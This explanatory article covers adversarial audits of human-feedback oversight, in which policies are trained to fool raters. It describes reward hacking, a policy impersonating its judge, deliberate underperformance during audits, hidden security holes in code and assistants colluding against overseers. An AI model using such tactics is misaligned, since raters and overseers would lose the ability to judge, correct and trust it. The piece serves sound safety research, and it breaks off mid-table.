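# Training adversarial policies against human raters to audit oversight pipelines

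## How human ratings train a model, and what it means to audit them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. Developers use it where nobody can write a formula for success, such as for what makes an answer helpful or a summary fair. Most people who see two answers can say which they prefer, and a model can learn from many such choices. The method played a large part in ChatGPT's success and remains a standard stage in training language models.

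Training a model on human ratings makes its behavior depend on the raters' judgment. If raters make a mistake predictably, training can reward that mistake. One proposed safeguard is an adversarial audit, in which developers deliberately train a separate model to win approval for bad outputs, study how it succeeds, and fix the rating process before an ordinary model exploits the same weakness.

### From ratings to a trained model

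RLHF starts from a language model that already follows instructions. Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual next steps.

First, a rater, meaning any person whose judgements train or evaluate a model, reads a prompt and two answers and marks a preference, often on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Training usually keeps only which answer the rater preferred, not how strongly. The preferred answer may still be incorrect, because a rater can honestly prefer the less wrong of two wrong answers.

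Ratings are expensive (Lambert puts the cost of a smaller contract at about $500,000), and training needs far more judgements than people can supply. Developers therefore fit a reward model, which predicts raters' preferences and takes the raters' place during training. The model gives each answer a score r and estimates the probability that a rater will prefer answer A to answer B as σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ converts any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. To fit the model, developers adjust it to make the average of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all the recorded choices as small as possible.

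Developers then optimise the model against the reward model. At this stage the model being trained is called a policy, meaning a rule for choosing outputs. It generates answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Most developers also subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the policy's output probabilities move away from those of the model it started as. Without a constraint like this, the policy tends to produce answers that score well for the wrong reasons.

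The oversight pipeline is everything that turns an output into a reward. It includes the raters, their instructions and time limits, any AI assistance they get, the rule for combining their votes, and the reward model.

### Three rewards and the gaps between them

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities that are often all called "reward". The difference is clear in its programming task, which relies on unit tests. Each unit test runs a program on one input and compares the output with the correct one.

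| Quantity | Meaning | In the programming task |
|---|---|---|
| R* | True quality, which developers actually want | The program passes every unit test, 34 on average |
| R-human | The verdict of a rater with limited time | A student approves the program within ten minutes |
| R-train | The reward that training uses | The program passes the two simplest unit tests |

R-human differs from R* because raters run short of time, miss subtle errors and rely on shortcuts, and because they tend to approve answers that sound confident, flatter them or run long. Lambert also describes prefix bias, where the opening of an answer has an outsized effect on which answer raters prefer.

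R-train differs from R-human because it only approximates the raters' judgments. A reward model is trained on a finite set of human choices and must generalize to the rest, so it can give a high score to an output that any rater would reject. In the programming task, Wen and colleagues had too few ratings to fit a reward model, so they built R-train by hand after a pilot study in which students wrote about 2.4 simple tests per program. R-train correlated with the students' verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 between one student and another. R* correlated with those verdicts at only 0.49, which suggests that R-train matched the students partly by reproducing their errors.

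Reward hacking means raising R-train without doing the intended task better. It often shows up as what Lambert calls over-optimisation, in which the measured reward and true quality rise together for a while, then the reward keeps climbing as quality falls. Whether people catch it depends on which gap the policy exploits. If it exploits the copying gap, for example by repeating rare words that happen to score well, a person who reads the output will reject it. If it exploits the raters' own errors, R-train and R-human rise together while R* stays flat, and nobody in the pipeline notices. Wen and colleagues observed this second pattern under ordinary RLHF.

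### Random and systematic error

Using more raters reduces the effect of random errors. Suppose three raters judge an answer independently and each errs 20% of the time. The majority is wrong when two or all three of them err, which has probability 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104, or 10.4%.

If the answer has a feature that fools each rater 80% of the time, perhaps a confident citation that nobody has time to look up, the same sum becomes 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 + 0.8³ = 0.896. The majority is then wrong 89.6% of the time, more often than any single rater. With eleven raters, the majority is wrong 1.2% of the time in the earlier case and 98.8% in this one. Errors that raters make predictably and in the same direction are systematic, and adding raters makes the majority more likely to repeat them.

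An acceptable average error rate can also mask systematic error. If 5% of ordinary answers contain the feature, each rater errs 23% of the time overall and the majority about 14%, so a routine quality check would raise little concern. If a policy then learns to put the feature into every answer, the majority's error rate rises to 89.6%, even though the raters haven't changed.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts this in general terms by modelling human judgement as a function with some randomness. Asking the same question repeatedly averages out the randomness, but where the function is systematically wrong, the only remedy is to ask different questions. Knowing that people err on at most some small fraction of questions doesn't help much unless one also knows which questions, because a trained model may steer nearly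 all of its questions into that fraction.

Real experts can share errors. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, Dooskin (2026) reports that 15 experts predicted which of two web page designs had won a real commercial trial. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.53 against one another and about 0 against the actual outcomes. Dooskin estimates that their 15 opinions were equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones. However, this was one company's exercise on web design, and raters of AI answers may do better. Lambert describes human preference data as "high-noise and low-bias" compared with the judgements of AI models, which would make random error a bigger problem than shared error.

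### Sandwiching, and why an audit needs ground truth

To count a judge's errors, researchers need a better judge. Ajeya Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021) proposed a way to provide one, called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which a model's ability lies between that of two groups of people. The less capable group tries to get reliable work out of the model without help from the more capable group, which only checks the work at the end. The purpose is to practice scalable oversight, the supervision of models on work that their supervisors cannot easily judge.

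Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, turned the proposal into an experiment. In one of two tasks, participants had five minutes to answer questions about a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, and they could consult an unreliable AI assistant. An existing answer key replaced the experts. Participants with the assistant scored higher than the assistant alone, and up to 36 percentage points higher than they did unaided. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the same design to users who lack software expertise, with an expert who judges the output but takes no part in producing it.

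However, the weak side must actually be weak. In each task, Bowman and colleagues left out the results of one of their five participants because that person did so well unaided. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed earlier work of this type in *Confirmation Bias* (2026) and concluded that its good results were probably due partly to people knowing things the models didn't. That advantage shrinks as models improve.

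An adversarial audit uses the sandwiching setup. The raters are the weak overseer, and the level above them is ground truth, a trusted answer about each output's real quality that the raters do not see. Without ground truth, a high approval rate may mean that the outputs are good or that the raters were fooled. Agreement among raters cannot show which is true, as the example of the web design experts shows. Training the adversarial policy also requires ground truth, because training can only reward bad outputs if something identifies them as bad.

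Auditors can get the correct answer from answer keys or unit tests. Where those don't exist, they can use a reference overseer, a better informed or more expensive judge whose verdict they treat as correct for the audit. Some tasks have neither. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda on human supervision, assumes that outputs have a quality that someone could in theory know. *Users as Annotators* (2025) notes that subjective preferences often have no true answer, and *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) expects experts to still disagree about parts of hard research problems even after splitting them into easier pieces. For such tasks, auditors have to use a checkable substitute and judge whether the results apply to the real task.

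### The audit as a loop

Auditors first choose a pipeline and a setting. Raters who do well on essays may do badly on code, and a pipeline with a five-minute limit differs from one with a fifty-minute limit. The auditors then find tasks of the same kind for which they have ground truth.

Next they train the adversarial policy. Ordinary training would reward the policy with S-test, the score the tested overseer gives an output. The audit adds an adversarial incentive, an extra reward for outputs that the tested overseer scores higher than the reference overseer does. In a simple form, the total reward is S-test + λ(S-test − S-ref), where S-ref is the reference overseer's score. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary training, and raising it pushes the policy harder towards outputs that only look good. *Evaluating oversight robustness with incentivized reward* describes a small version of this audit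 based on the party game Codenames. It used simulated overseers, whose flaws the experimenters had chosen, and incentives of several strengths. Some oversight techniques fully compensated for the flaws in that setting, but they needed more compute.

Real raters then judge the policy's outputs. The main measure is the false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that the raters approve. Suppose they approve 60 of 200 wrong answers from an ordinary model and 120 of 200 from the adversarial policy. The rate has doubled from 30% to 60%, so the adversary has found a weakness in their judgment that ordinary mistakes did not reveal. The comparison is fair only if the questions are similar, so Wen and colleagues computed their rates on questions that both of their models got wrong.

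Raters also have to see correct answers, because a rater who rejects everything has a false positive rate of zero but is useless. UK AISI warns that people who check almost entirely harmless material find it hard to stay alert for the rare failure. An audit in which half the outputs are bad may therefore make a pipeline look better than it is in daily use.

Next, the auditors sort the approved errors by kind, because different kinds need different repairs. Giving raters more time may help if they missed a flaw because they ran out of time, but it may do nothing if they trusted a confident tone. UK AISI's list of ideas to test includes weighting votes by raters' confidence, letting raters discuss an answer before they vote, and giving them AI assistants. Finally, the auditors train a new adversarial policy against the repaired pipeline and repeat the process. They need a new policy because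 the old one's outputs test only for the old errors, and a repair can create new ones. For example, raters with an AI assistant may start to follow it uncritically.

### Attacks on reward models, and fixed test questions

Much research on reward hacking involves no human raters. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), a large "gold" reward model replaces human labellers, and smaller reward models learn to imitate it. A policy then optimises against the imitation. Such experiments cheaply measure how far the imitation departs from the gold model, but they cannot uncover human errors, because the gold model's scores count as correct by definition.

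*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR.AI, rates the risk of exploitation as high wherever a policy trains against a learned reward model, because the policy can exploit errors in how the model copies human ratings. Developers can reduce this risk by continuing to collect ratings of the current policy's outputs and refitting the reward model during training. This fails when the outputs fool the raters themselves, since the new ratings then repeat the old mistake. An audit of the whole pipeline looks for those cases.

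Fixed test questions are the other closely related method. Organisations that collect ratings often include questions with known answers to check who is paying attention. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) tried this on 90 people from Prolific, a site that recruits paid research participants. Those who got every known-answer question right were also more accurate, on average, on seven other questions. So the method does identify careless raters, but its questions stay the same while a policy in training keeps changing, and each question tests a weakness its writer already had in mind. Careful raters who share a blind spot can still pass every question, so a filter based on the test would keep them.

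### The dispute

Supporters of adversarial audits hold that developers should test a pipeline against the model it has to judge, and that if a determined attempt to fool the pipeline fails, this is good evidence that it is adequate for that model in that setting. Others would spend the effort on repair. They can point out that many biases are already known, and that a better protocol might tolerate errors nobody has located. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* tries to design such a protocol. Much of the disagreement is factual, including whether raters share errors regular enough for a policy to learn and whether adversaries have found such errors in real people. If ordinary training finds the same errors unaided, an audit could either give early warning of them or be redundant. The cost of an audit depends on whether simulated raters and AI judges can stand in for people.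 Two other questions are how much a passed or failed audit proves, and whether it is right to train a model to deceive the people who rate it.

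## The case for training a policy to fool the raters

Ratings alone cannot show when raters were fooled. In 2023, Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, therefore proposed looking for these errors by building models that make the oversight process fail. The auditors search for a model that makes the overseers misjudge, whereas adversarial testing of AI usually means searching for inputs that make a model misbehave.

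Greenblatt and Shlegeris were concerned with more dangerous work than rating chatbot answers. In their main example, a company uses a model to write code for the datacenter that runs its most powerful models, and the model may be able to insert security holes that no reviewer would notice. Approving such code during training rewards the model for inserting the hole, and approving it in deployment lets the insecure code through. Much the same argument applies to ordinary raters, since a student with ten minutes to check a program may also approve a broken one.

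### Local adequacy

The auditors test for local adequacy. An oversight process is locally adequate for a particular model in a particular setting if it can detect when the model's actions in that setting would have harmful consequences, at least when the model itself predicts them. The process doesn't have to detect accidents that the model had no way to predict.

This property is deliberately narrow. Raters only have to withstand the model that developers are about to train or deploy, and developers test again when the model or the task changes. When one reader took the proposal as a way to extrapolate from weak models to strong ones, Shlegeris objected that auditors should run the test on the model they care about, in every situation where they plan to deploy it.

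A simpler test is to train a model on the ratings and compare its answers with ground truth, as in sandwiching. Greenblatt and Shlegeris think this is not enough, because many different policies can earn the same high rating, including some whose answers only look good. A good result shows only what one training run produced. A model with aims of its own might also answer well on topics where it knows its developers have the answers, and badly elsewhere. An adversarial audit removes that option by rewarding the model for bad answers on topics where the auditors can recognise them.

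Mathematically, the audit looks for a worst case. Let A(π) be the average score that raters give a policy π, let Q(π) be the true quality of its outputs, and let a be the score that ordinary training typically reaches. Let V be the lowest Q(π) among all policies with A(π) ≥ a. If ordinary training later produces a policy that scores a or more in this setting, its quality must be at least V. Developers therefore don't need to predict which policy training will find if V is acceptable, but if V is terrible, good ratings cannot rule out a terrible policy.

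Greenblatt and Shlegeris suggest one standard for the adversary's scores. Its average score must beat the tenth percentile of scores from normal training, and none of its actions may score much worse than the worst that normal training produces.

If a change in training made a model more inclined to answer honestly but left the raters as easy to fool as before, sandwiching would detect the improvement and a search for the worst policy would miss it. Greenblatt and Shlegeris recommend using both methods.

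### Why search finds what sampling misses

*AI Finds A Way* (2026), which collects many examples of reward hacking, concludes that training on an imperfect reward often encourages behavior that exploits the imperfections. A calculation shows that a random check can badly underestimate the problem.

Suppose 5% of a model's wrong answers have a feature like the one in the earlier example, which raises the approval rate for wrong answers from 20% to 80%. In a random sample of 200 wrong answers, raters will approve about 8 of the 10 with the feature and 38 of the 190 without it, or 23% overall. Even an auditor who rereads all 46 approved answers may not spot the pattern, because most of them don't have the feature.

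To search for answers that fool the raters, a policy writes many wrong answers in each round, keeps the ones raters approve, and learns to write more like them. Raters approve an answer with the feature four times as often as one without it, so each round quadruples the odds that an answer has the feature.

| Round | Wrong answers with the feature | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 5% | 23% |
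| 1 | 17% | 30% |
| 2 | 46% | 47% |
| 3 | 77% | 66% |
| 4 | 93% | 76% |
| 5 | 98% | 79% |

The rate approaches 80%. Real reinforcement learning moves in smaller steps, but in the same direction.

A searching policy can find a rare feature that random sampling would probably miss. If only one wrong answer in 10,000 has the feature, a random sample of 200 will miss it about 98% of the time. The searching policy still reaches 96% after nine rounds, provided it writes enough answers in the early rounds for the feature to appear.

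Every answer in this calculation is wrong, and guaranteeing that requires ground truth. If the policy could also write correct answers and raters approved 90% of them, training would favour correct answers over the feature. The flaw would then stay hidden until the questions became too hard for the model.

The gap between sampling and search matters most for raters whose judgements train the model. As *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* points out, a policy is more likely to exploit a component that supplies its training signal than one whose output has little to do with the policy's goal, such as a tool for inspecting the model's internals. Greenblatt and Shlegeris disagree with the paper about reward models because they expect regular refitting to keep the policy from exploiting those models too much. Their audit therefore targets the people and tools behind the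 reward model.

### Finding failures that auditors can see

The failures that worry developers are by definition ones their overseers miss. Auditors therefore need a proxy failure, a bad act that they can observe but that is as hard to get past the overseers as the real one. Greenblatt and Shlegeris describe four ways to get one.

Auditors can check answers more thoroughly than developers could throughout training. A specialist might spend a day on an answer that a rater judged in ten minutes, and any answer the rater approves but the specialist rejects counts as a failure. Many developers already validate their data this way. The method cannot reveal errors that the specialist and the rater both make.

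Auditors can also replace the act they fear with one that has a visible effect. In the datacenter example, they train the model to write code that passes review and, when someone runs it, deletes a particular file on a server the model has no permission to use. Real sabotage would also begin by gaining the ability to run commands on that server, and would differ only in what the model did next. If the model can't delete the file without alerting the reviewers, it probably couldn't do the subtler damage either. This method works for flagrant acts but is less useful for detecting an answer that is merely less helpful than it could have been.

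When auditors can't reliably tell which answers in a field are right, they can run the test in a comparable field where they know more. Suppose mathematicians in a new subfield will be judging a model's research advice. The auditors pick an established field, such as number theory, and recruit raters who know as much about it as the real overseers know about the new subfield. They treat the judgments of experienced number theorists as ground truth, then train the model to give advice that the raters like and the experts reject. Political forecasts allow a similar test, in which the raters see only what people knew before some past date and the auditors know what happened next.

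Auditors can even test raters without knowing the right answer, by training two copies of a model to win approval while directly contradicting each other. If raters approve both a yes and a no to the same question, they have approved at least one wrong answer, even if nobody knows which. Failing to find such a pair is weaker evidence that the raters are reliable, because their errors might push both copies towards the same wrong answer. Greenblatt and Shlegeris would therefore combine this method with tests that have ground truth.

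A search that finds no weakness is reassuring only if the proxy resembles the real failure closely enough and the training gets the model's full effort. The second condition is called capability elicitation, meaning that training on a reward gets the model to score as high as it would if it were trying. A model that held back during the audit could leave a weakness undiscovered and use it later.

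Greenblatt and Shlegeris expect both conditions to hold in many of the cases that matter. They think models will become useful and dangerous before they can defeat elicitation in ways developers can't fix. They also think inventing a deception is much easier than carrying it out, so people may be able to anticipate the strategies of models somewhat smarter than themselves. They expect that to stop being true eventually. A developer would have to check these predictions again for each new model.

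Pipelines with AI assistants are harder to audit because an assistant might cooperate with the policy to make a bad answer look good. The auditors would then have to train the assistant and the policy together as adversaries. Greenblatt and Shlegeris could not state this version of the test formally. Every procedure they wrote down had a counterexample, although these seemed unrealistic to them.

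### The adversarial incentive

Greenblatt and Shlegeris suggest rewarding the adversary for scoring well with the overseer being tested and badly with the experts who act as the reference overseer. The reward is α × S-test − (1 − α) × S-ref, where S-test is the tested overseer's score, S-ref is the reference overseer's score, and α is a weight between zero and one. Setting α = 1 gives ordinary training, and lowering α makes the policy give up more of the tested overseer's approval in return for worse outputs.

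When both overseers give an output the same score s, this formula gives a reward of (2α − 1)s, which is only 0.4s at α = 0.7 and zero at α = 0.5. A policy facing flawless raters would therefore have little or nothing to learn from. *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* (2025) aims for a reward that stays the same whenever the overseers agree, because an earlier version without that property had made training worse even with a flawless overseer. The formula given earlier, S-test + λ(S-test − S-ref), has this property because agreement makes the gap zero and leaves only S-test.

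With λ = 0.75, an output that both overseers score at 4 earns 4. If the tested overseer scores it at 4 and the reference overseer at 2, it earns 4 + 0.75 × 2 = 5.5. The policy therefore gains from fooling the tested overseer, but not from an output that both overseers reject.

A reader of the experiment proposed a different objective for detecting models that underperform on purpose. The policy would minimise the reference score and incur a penalty only if the tested overseer's score fell below a set floor. This is closer to the worst-case search described above. It also suits pipelines in which raters either approve or reject, because the adversary only has to get approved.

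### The Codenames experiment

The experimenters tested the incentive in a simplified version of the party game Codenames. Each round has six good words and four bad ones. A language model (a fine-tuned Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters) gives a one-word clue. A fixed program then guesses words in order of how closely they relate to the clue, and stops when it guesses a bad word. The true score is the number of good words it guessed. If the clue is "ocean" and the program guesses "whale", "ship", "island" and then the bad word "bottle", the true score is 3.

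The overseer is another short program, which predicts the score by asking the guesser which of two words is closer to the clue. The experimenters gave it one of three flaws:

- The lazy overseer skips two of the six good words, so it sometimes scores a clue too low.
- The negligent overseer skips two of the four bad words, so it sometimes scores a clue too high. If it never checks "bottle", it keeps counting good words after the guesser would have stopped.
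- The biased overseer looks at every bad word but halves how closely two of them relate to the clue, which also makes its scores too high.

They compare these flaws with those of a person judging a draft law, who may fail to think through all its benefits, miss a phrase with legal significance, or be attached to certain details.

They also used three training protocols. In the base protocol, the overseer works out the score alone. In consultancy, the policy lists the good words its clue targets, and the overseer decides whether the guesser would pick them all. In critiques, a second model trained alongside the policy names bad words it expects the guesser to pick before one of the targets, and the overseer decides whether any objection is valid.

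The experimenters tested each trained policy on 4,096 random games. The table gives the average scores without the adversarial incentive and with λ = 0.75. The overseer's scores under consultancy and critiques are on a different scale from the true score, so they are comparable only within a row.

| Protocol | Overseer | True score, λ = 0 | True score, λ = 0.75 | Overseer's score, λ = 0 | Overseer's score, λ = 0.75 |
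|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | No flaw | 3.29 | 3.29 | 3.29 | 3.29 |
| Base | Lazy | 3.06 | 2.71 | 2.40 | 2.30 |
| Base | Negligent | 2.78 | 1.73 | 4.22 | 4.00 |
| Base | Biased | 2.69 | 1.46 | 4.26 | 3.94 |
| Consultancy | No flaw or lazy | 3.11 | 3.11 | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| Consultancy | Negligent | 2.70 | 2.35 | 2.10 | 2.04 |
| Consultancy | Biased | 2.76 | 2.38 | 2.14 | 2.12 |
| Critiques | No flaw, lazy or negligent | 2.95 | 2.87 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
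| Critiques | Biased | 2.60 | 2.40 | 1.90 | 2.12 |

With a negligent overseer in the base protocol, the incentive cut the true score by 38%, from 2.78 to 1.73, while the overseer's score fell by 5%, from 4.22 to 4.00. This trade raised the policy's reward under the formula. At λ = 0.75, the ordinary policy's averages would earn 4.22 + 0.75 × 1.44 = 5.30, while the adversary's earn 4.00 + 0.75 × 2.27 = 5.70.

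This overseer scored the ordinary policy 1.44 points too high, so ordinary training had already exploited it to some extent. The incentive showed how much further a policy could exploit the same weakness. In a milder case, where the overseer skipped only one bad word, an incentive of 0.375 lowered the true score by about 0.65 but the overseer's by about 0.05, so someone watching only the overseer's score would hardly have noticed the decline.

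The lazy overseer's predictions rose from 49% to 66% correct under the adversarial incentive, because the policy stopped earning points that the overseer wasn't counting. An overseer's accuracy can therefore improve while the outputs get worse, so an audit has to report the outputs' true quality as well.

Consultancy did not protect a negligent overseer from exploitation, although it appeared to when tested with the trained policies. With those policies, the incentive lowered the true score by 0.35 in consultancy, compared with 1.05 in the base protocol. The experimenters also ran a cruder search, which drew clues at random and kept whichever earned the highest reward. With this search, the incentive lowered the true score from 2.16 to 1.09 in consultancy and from 2.16 to 1.12 in the base protocol. The language model was probably worse at finding the weakness in consultancy, and the experimenters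 acknowledge that longer training might have produced a larger effect. This illustrates why audits need the elicitation condition, since a weak adversary can make a weak pipeline look strong.

### Why critiques covered negligence but not bias

A negligent overseer can compare words correctly but fails to check some of them. When the critic points to a bad word, the overseer makes the comparison it would have skipped and gets it right. Consultancy fixes laziness in a similar way, because the policy lists the good words and the overseer no longer has to find them.

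The biased overseer fails at a later step, the final judgement, so help with finding things to judge cannot correct the error. Even when the critic points to the right bad word, the overseer can underestimate how close it is to the clue and dismiss a valid objection. The experimenters suggest that combining several overseers might work if people are biased in different ways. If people share a bias, they expect the problem to be much harder to fix, and they recommend studying how people are biased in their final judgements.

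Critiques also took less oversight work. A flawless overseer made about 9 word comparisons per clue in the base protocol, 4.5 in consultancy and 2.25 in critiques. However, critiques needed roughly twice as much compute per training step as consultancy, and they led the policy to a strange strategy of targeting either all six good words or none.

Critics in the game also had nothing to gain by misleading the overseer. As a reader noted in a comment on *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking*, the best objection was always the bad word that determined the true score. In real disputes, a critic can raise a persuasive objection to a correct answer. The experimenters replied that a biased overseer could cover this case if it overestimated how close a bad word was, but the one they tested underestimated it. They also gave the adversarial incentive only to the model that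 wrote the clues, so the experiment did not test whether a critic and a policy might work together against the overseer.

A more basic limitation of simulated overseers is that the experimenters put the flaws there themselves. They note that the code directly determined whether a protocol covered a flaw, and they stopped redundant training runs once the early steps proved identical. The experiment shows that an adversarial incentive can expose a known flaw and that the strength of the search matters, but it cannot show which flaws real raters have or whether their errors are regular enough for a policy to learn. A program also answers consistently however many questions it gets, while people get tired and may become suspicious. The final runs used roughly a hundred times more data than the experimenters first tried, and collecting that many judgements from people would be expensive.

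### From finding errors to fixing them

An audit is useful only if someone can act on what it finds. *Let's use AI to harden human defenses against AI* proposes a way to do this. A "deceiver" model learns to get people to reward bad work, an "analyser" model studies how it succeeded, and a "detector" model learns to warn raters when the same technique appears again. People must be able to recognise the techniques once they are pointed out, so that they can check the detector's warnings. Repeating the exercise with each new generation of models would reveal their techniques before deployment. The paper also acknowledges that the worst forms of manipulation may depend too much on context for a general detector to catch, or that developers may solve them anyway.

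It is also unclear whether repeated repairs ever produce a robust overseer. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) raises this problem for adversarial training of models, which may protect against one easily found kind of attack but not others. Repairs to a rating process could have the same limit.

Shlegeris later expressed regret that nobody had developed the 2023 arguments much further and that there was still little empirical research on them. By late 2026 this was only partly true. Besides the Codenames experiment, Terekhov, Gulcehre and colleagues (2026) ran what they describe as an adversarial evaluation of this kind in *Diffuse AI Control on Fuzzy Tasks*. They found that a weak AI judge of research proposals was easy to fool until they improved its instructions with help from a better informed judge.

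Brown-Cohen and Kenton found in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that a model trained against an AI judge learns to fool it, and that adding a debate opponent reduces the problem. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* proposes a common measure for comparing oversight methods.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) analyses chains of supervision, in which trusted models oversee stronger ones that then become the next overseers. In its numerical examples, oversight succeeds less than 52% of the time when the supervised system is 400 Elo points stronger than the first overseer. In chess, where the Elo scale comes from, a 400-point gap gives the stronger player an expected score of about 91%.

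The Codenames experiment and the studies by Terekhov and colleagues and by Brown-Cohen and Kenton used a program or an AI model as the overseer. Shlegeris's complaint therefore applies more strongly to audits of human raters than to audits of AI judges.

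## The case for repairing the rating process instead

An audit finds errors one kind at a time, so a repaired pipeline may still contain kinds that no adversary has found. Some researchers therefore prefer to improve the rating process itself, so that it gives good answers even when raters make errors nobody has identified. They propose modeling human error mathematically, adding an opposing AI model, giving raters better help, and collecting new ratings throughout training.

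### Tolerating errors in unknown places

Geoffrey Irving of UK AISI sets out the mathematical version in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. He starts from debate, in which two AI models argue for and against an answer in front of a judge. The theory behind debate is based on an ideal checking procedure that breaks a hard question into many small ones for people to answer. Running the whole procedure would give a safe answer but require far too many human judgements. A debate skips most of the steps because the models' disagreement picks out the few small questions that matter.

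The procedure has access only to people's answers, so Irving models human judgement as an oracle, a black box that takes a question and returns an answer. He writes this oracle as H: X → ΔY, where X is the set of questions, Y is the set of answers, and ΔY is the set of probability distributions over Y. For example, H might answer a question "yes" with probability 0.7 and "no" with probability 0.3.

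Irving then assumes that H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from some distribution μ, and that nobody knows which ones. The goal is a procedure that is safe whenever this assumption holds.

His candidate is a debate with one extra rule. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob argues that it is false. Bob may also choose a set of questions, containing at most a fraction ε of the questions under μ, and answer them in place of people whenever the debate reaches one. He will pick the questions and answers that hurt Alice most, so the rule simulates the worst errors people could make within that limit. If both debaters play perfectly, Alice wins exactly when she has an argument that survives any such set of errors.

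Suppose μ covers 10,000 small questions, all equally likely, and ε is 1%, so Bob may rewrite 100 answers. If Alice's case is a chain of five answers that must all be right, Bob rewrites one and wins. If Alice claims that more than half of the 10,000 answers are "yes", and 7,000 are, Bob can only reduce that number to 6,900. The rule therefore protects claims with a lot of independent support, but not claims that depend on a few judgements.

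Wei Dai, a commenter on the post, suspected that very little would survive. He imagined replacing people with an oracle that determines whether any given computer program will ever stop running. Only a tiny fraction of all programs are relevant to any particular one, so Bob could rewrite every relevant answer and stay within the limit. Alice would then win only if she could prove her case without the oracle. Irving did not address this analogy in his reply.

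Dai also asked how anyone could set ε, since many of the questions people would answer have no ground truth to compare with. Irving replied that a team with more expertise and time can sometimes produce more accurate answers, and comparing these with ordinary ones gives some idea of ε, provided the developers know μ. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stops making progress on useful work, then lower it a little. Irving conceded that this second option "isn't amazing". It doesn't measure how often people are wrong, and a system built to tolerate errors on 2% of questions offers no guarantee if people are wrong on 5%.

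The choice of μ matters too, since trained debaters may steer towards questions that people get wrong. Developers can always see which questions the debaters ask, but they would still have to measure how often people get them wrong. Measuring this requires a better informed judge and a policy trained to win, which are also the two main components of an adversarial audit.

Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, thought a single number was too crude to describe human error. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or lack the skill for the task, and many of those mistakes are close to random, but manipulation produces errors in a direction the manipulator chooses.

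### Training with an opponent

Debate can also serve as a training method. Brown-Cohen, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested it on competition-style mathematics problems, where they could check every final answer. One Gemini model played both debaters, writing a solution as Alice and then a critique of it as Bob. A language model acting as judge then voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. If six votes went to Alice, Alice received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25.

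The judge was a smaller Gemini model that solved about 67% of the problems on its own. It stayed fixed throughout training, while the policy started slightly below that accuracy and soon passed it. The debate runs never used the true answers as a reward, because the researchers kept them for measurement and for a separate comparison run.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on unseen problems |
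|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with an opposing critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed 2.1 points of the 4.7-point gap between the judge alone and the true answers, or about 45%. Brown-Cohen and Kenton put more weight on what happened after accuracy peaked. Accuracy fell with the judge alone, even as the reward kept rising, but levelled off near its peak when a critic was added. A developer without true answers couldn't tell when to stop training, so a method that keeps accuracy near its peak is more useful than the 2.1-point gain suggests.

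Brown-Cohen and Kenton found that a policy trained against the judge alone learned to exploit it in every setup they tried. The policy, Alice, began to write in an authoritative tone, declare problems flawed, and insert comments that impersonated the judge or the critic. When training was 30% complete, about 90% of solutions contained such impersonation. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that a strongly optimised policy will find the flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless developers add something to prevent it.

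Some plausible repairs failed. When the judge compared two solutions instead of grading one, the policy learned to exploit it faster. Asking Alice to set out numbered steps lowered the peak. Adding a critic that did not train alongside Alice either did not help or made results worse.

The critic also exploited the judge. In early runs, Bob's critiques grew longer because the judge favoured long answers, until Bob won on almost every problem and Alice's accuracy collapsed. The researchers then limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words, but Bob still used bold type, capital letters and complaints about the wording of problems alongside real objections. Telling Bob to confirm correct solutions made no lasting difference, because training rewarded Bob for arguing against them. Brown-Cohen and Kenton now regard exploiting the judge as the default result of debate training with current models.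 They acknowledge that a word limit may keep a critic from explaining a subtle error.

Bob may lie without defeating the purpose, because developers discard everything except Alice's first solution once training ends. The pressure only has to improve that solution, though the judge limits how much it can improve. In a separate run, the researchers rewarded Bob for persuading the judge of the true verdict. Bob learned this only slowly, although the same model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones.

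When the judge could not reason at length, adding a turn in which Alice answered the critique brought accuracy nearly back to the level reached with the normal judge. This is some evidence that debate can make up for a weak overseer. But the judge was a model closely related to the debaters, and the problems had definite answers. People judging an essay or a research plan may be weak in quite different ways.

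### When a critic helps a weak judge

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, did no training and tested only whether a critique improves a judge's verdict. They paired stronger debaters with weaker judges on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, one model wrote a solution and argued for it. In the debate condition, a critic also read the solution and said whether it agreed.

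The gains below are in macro-F1, a measure of the judge's classification that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions.

| Task | Debater | Judge | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from the critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
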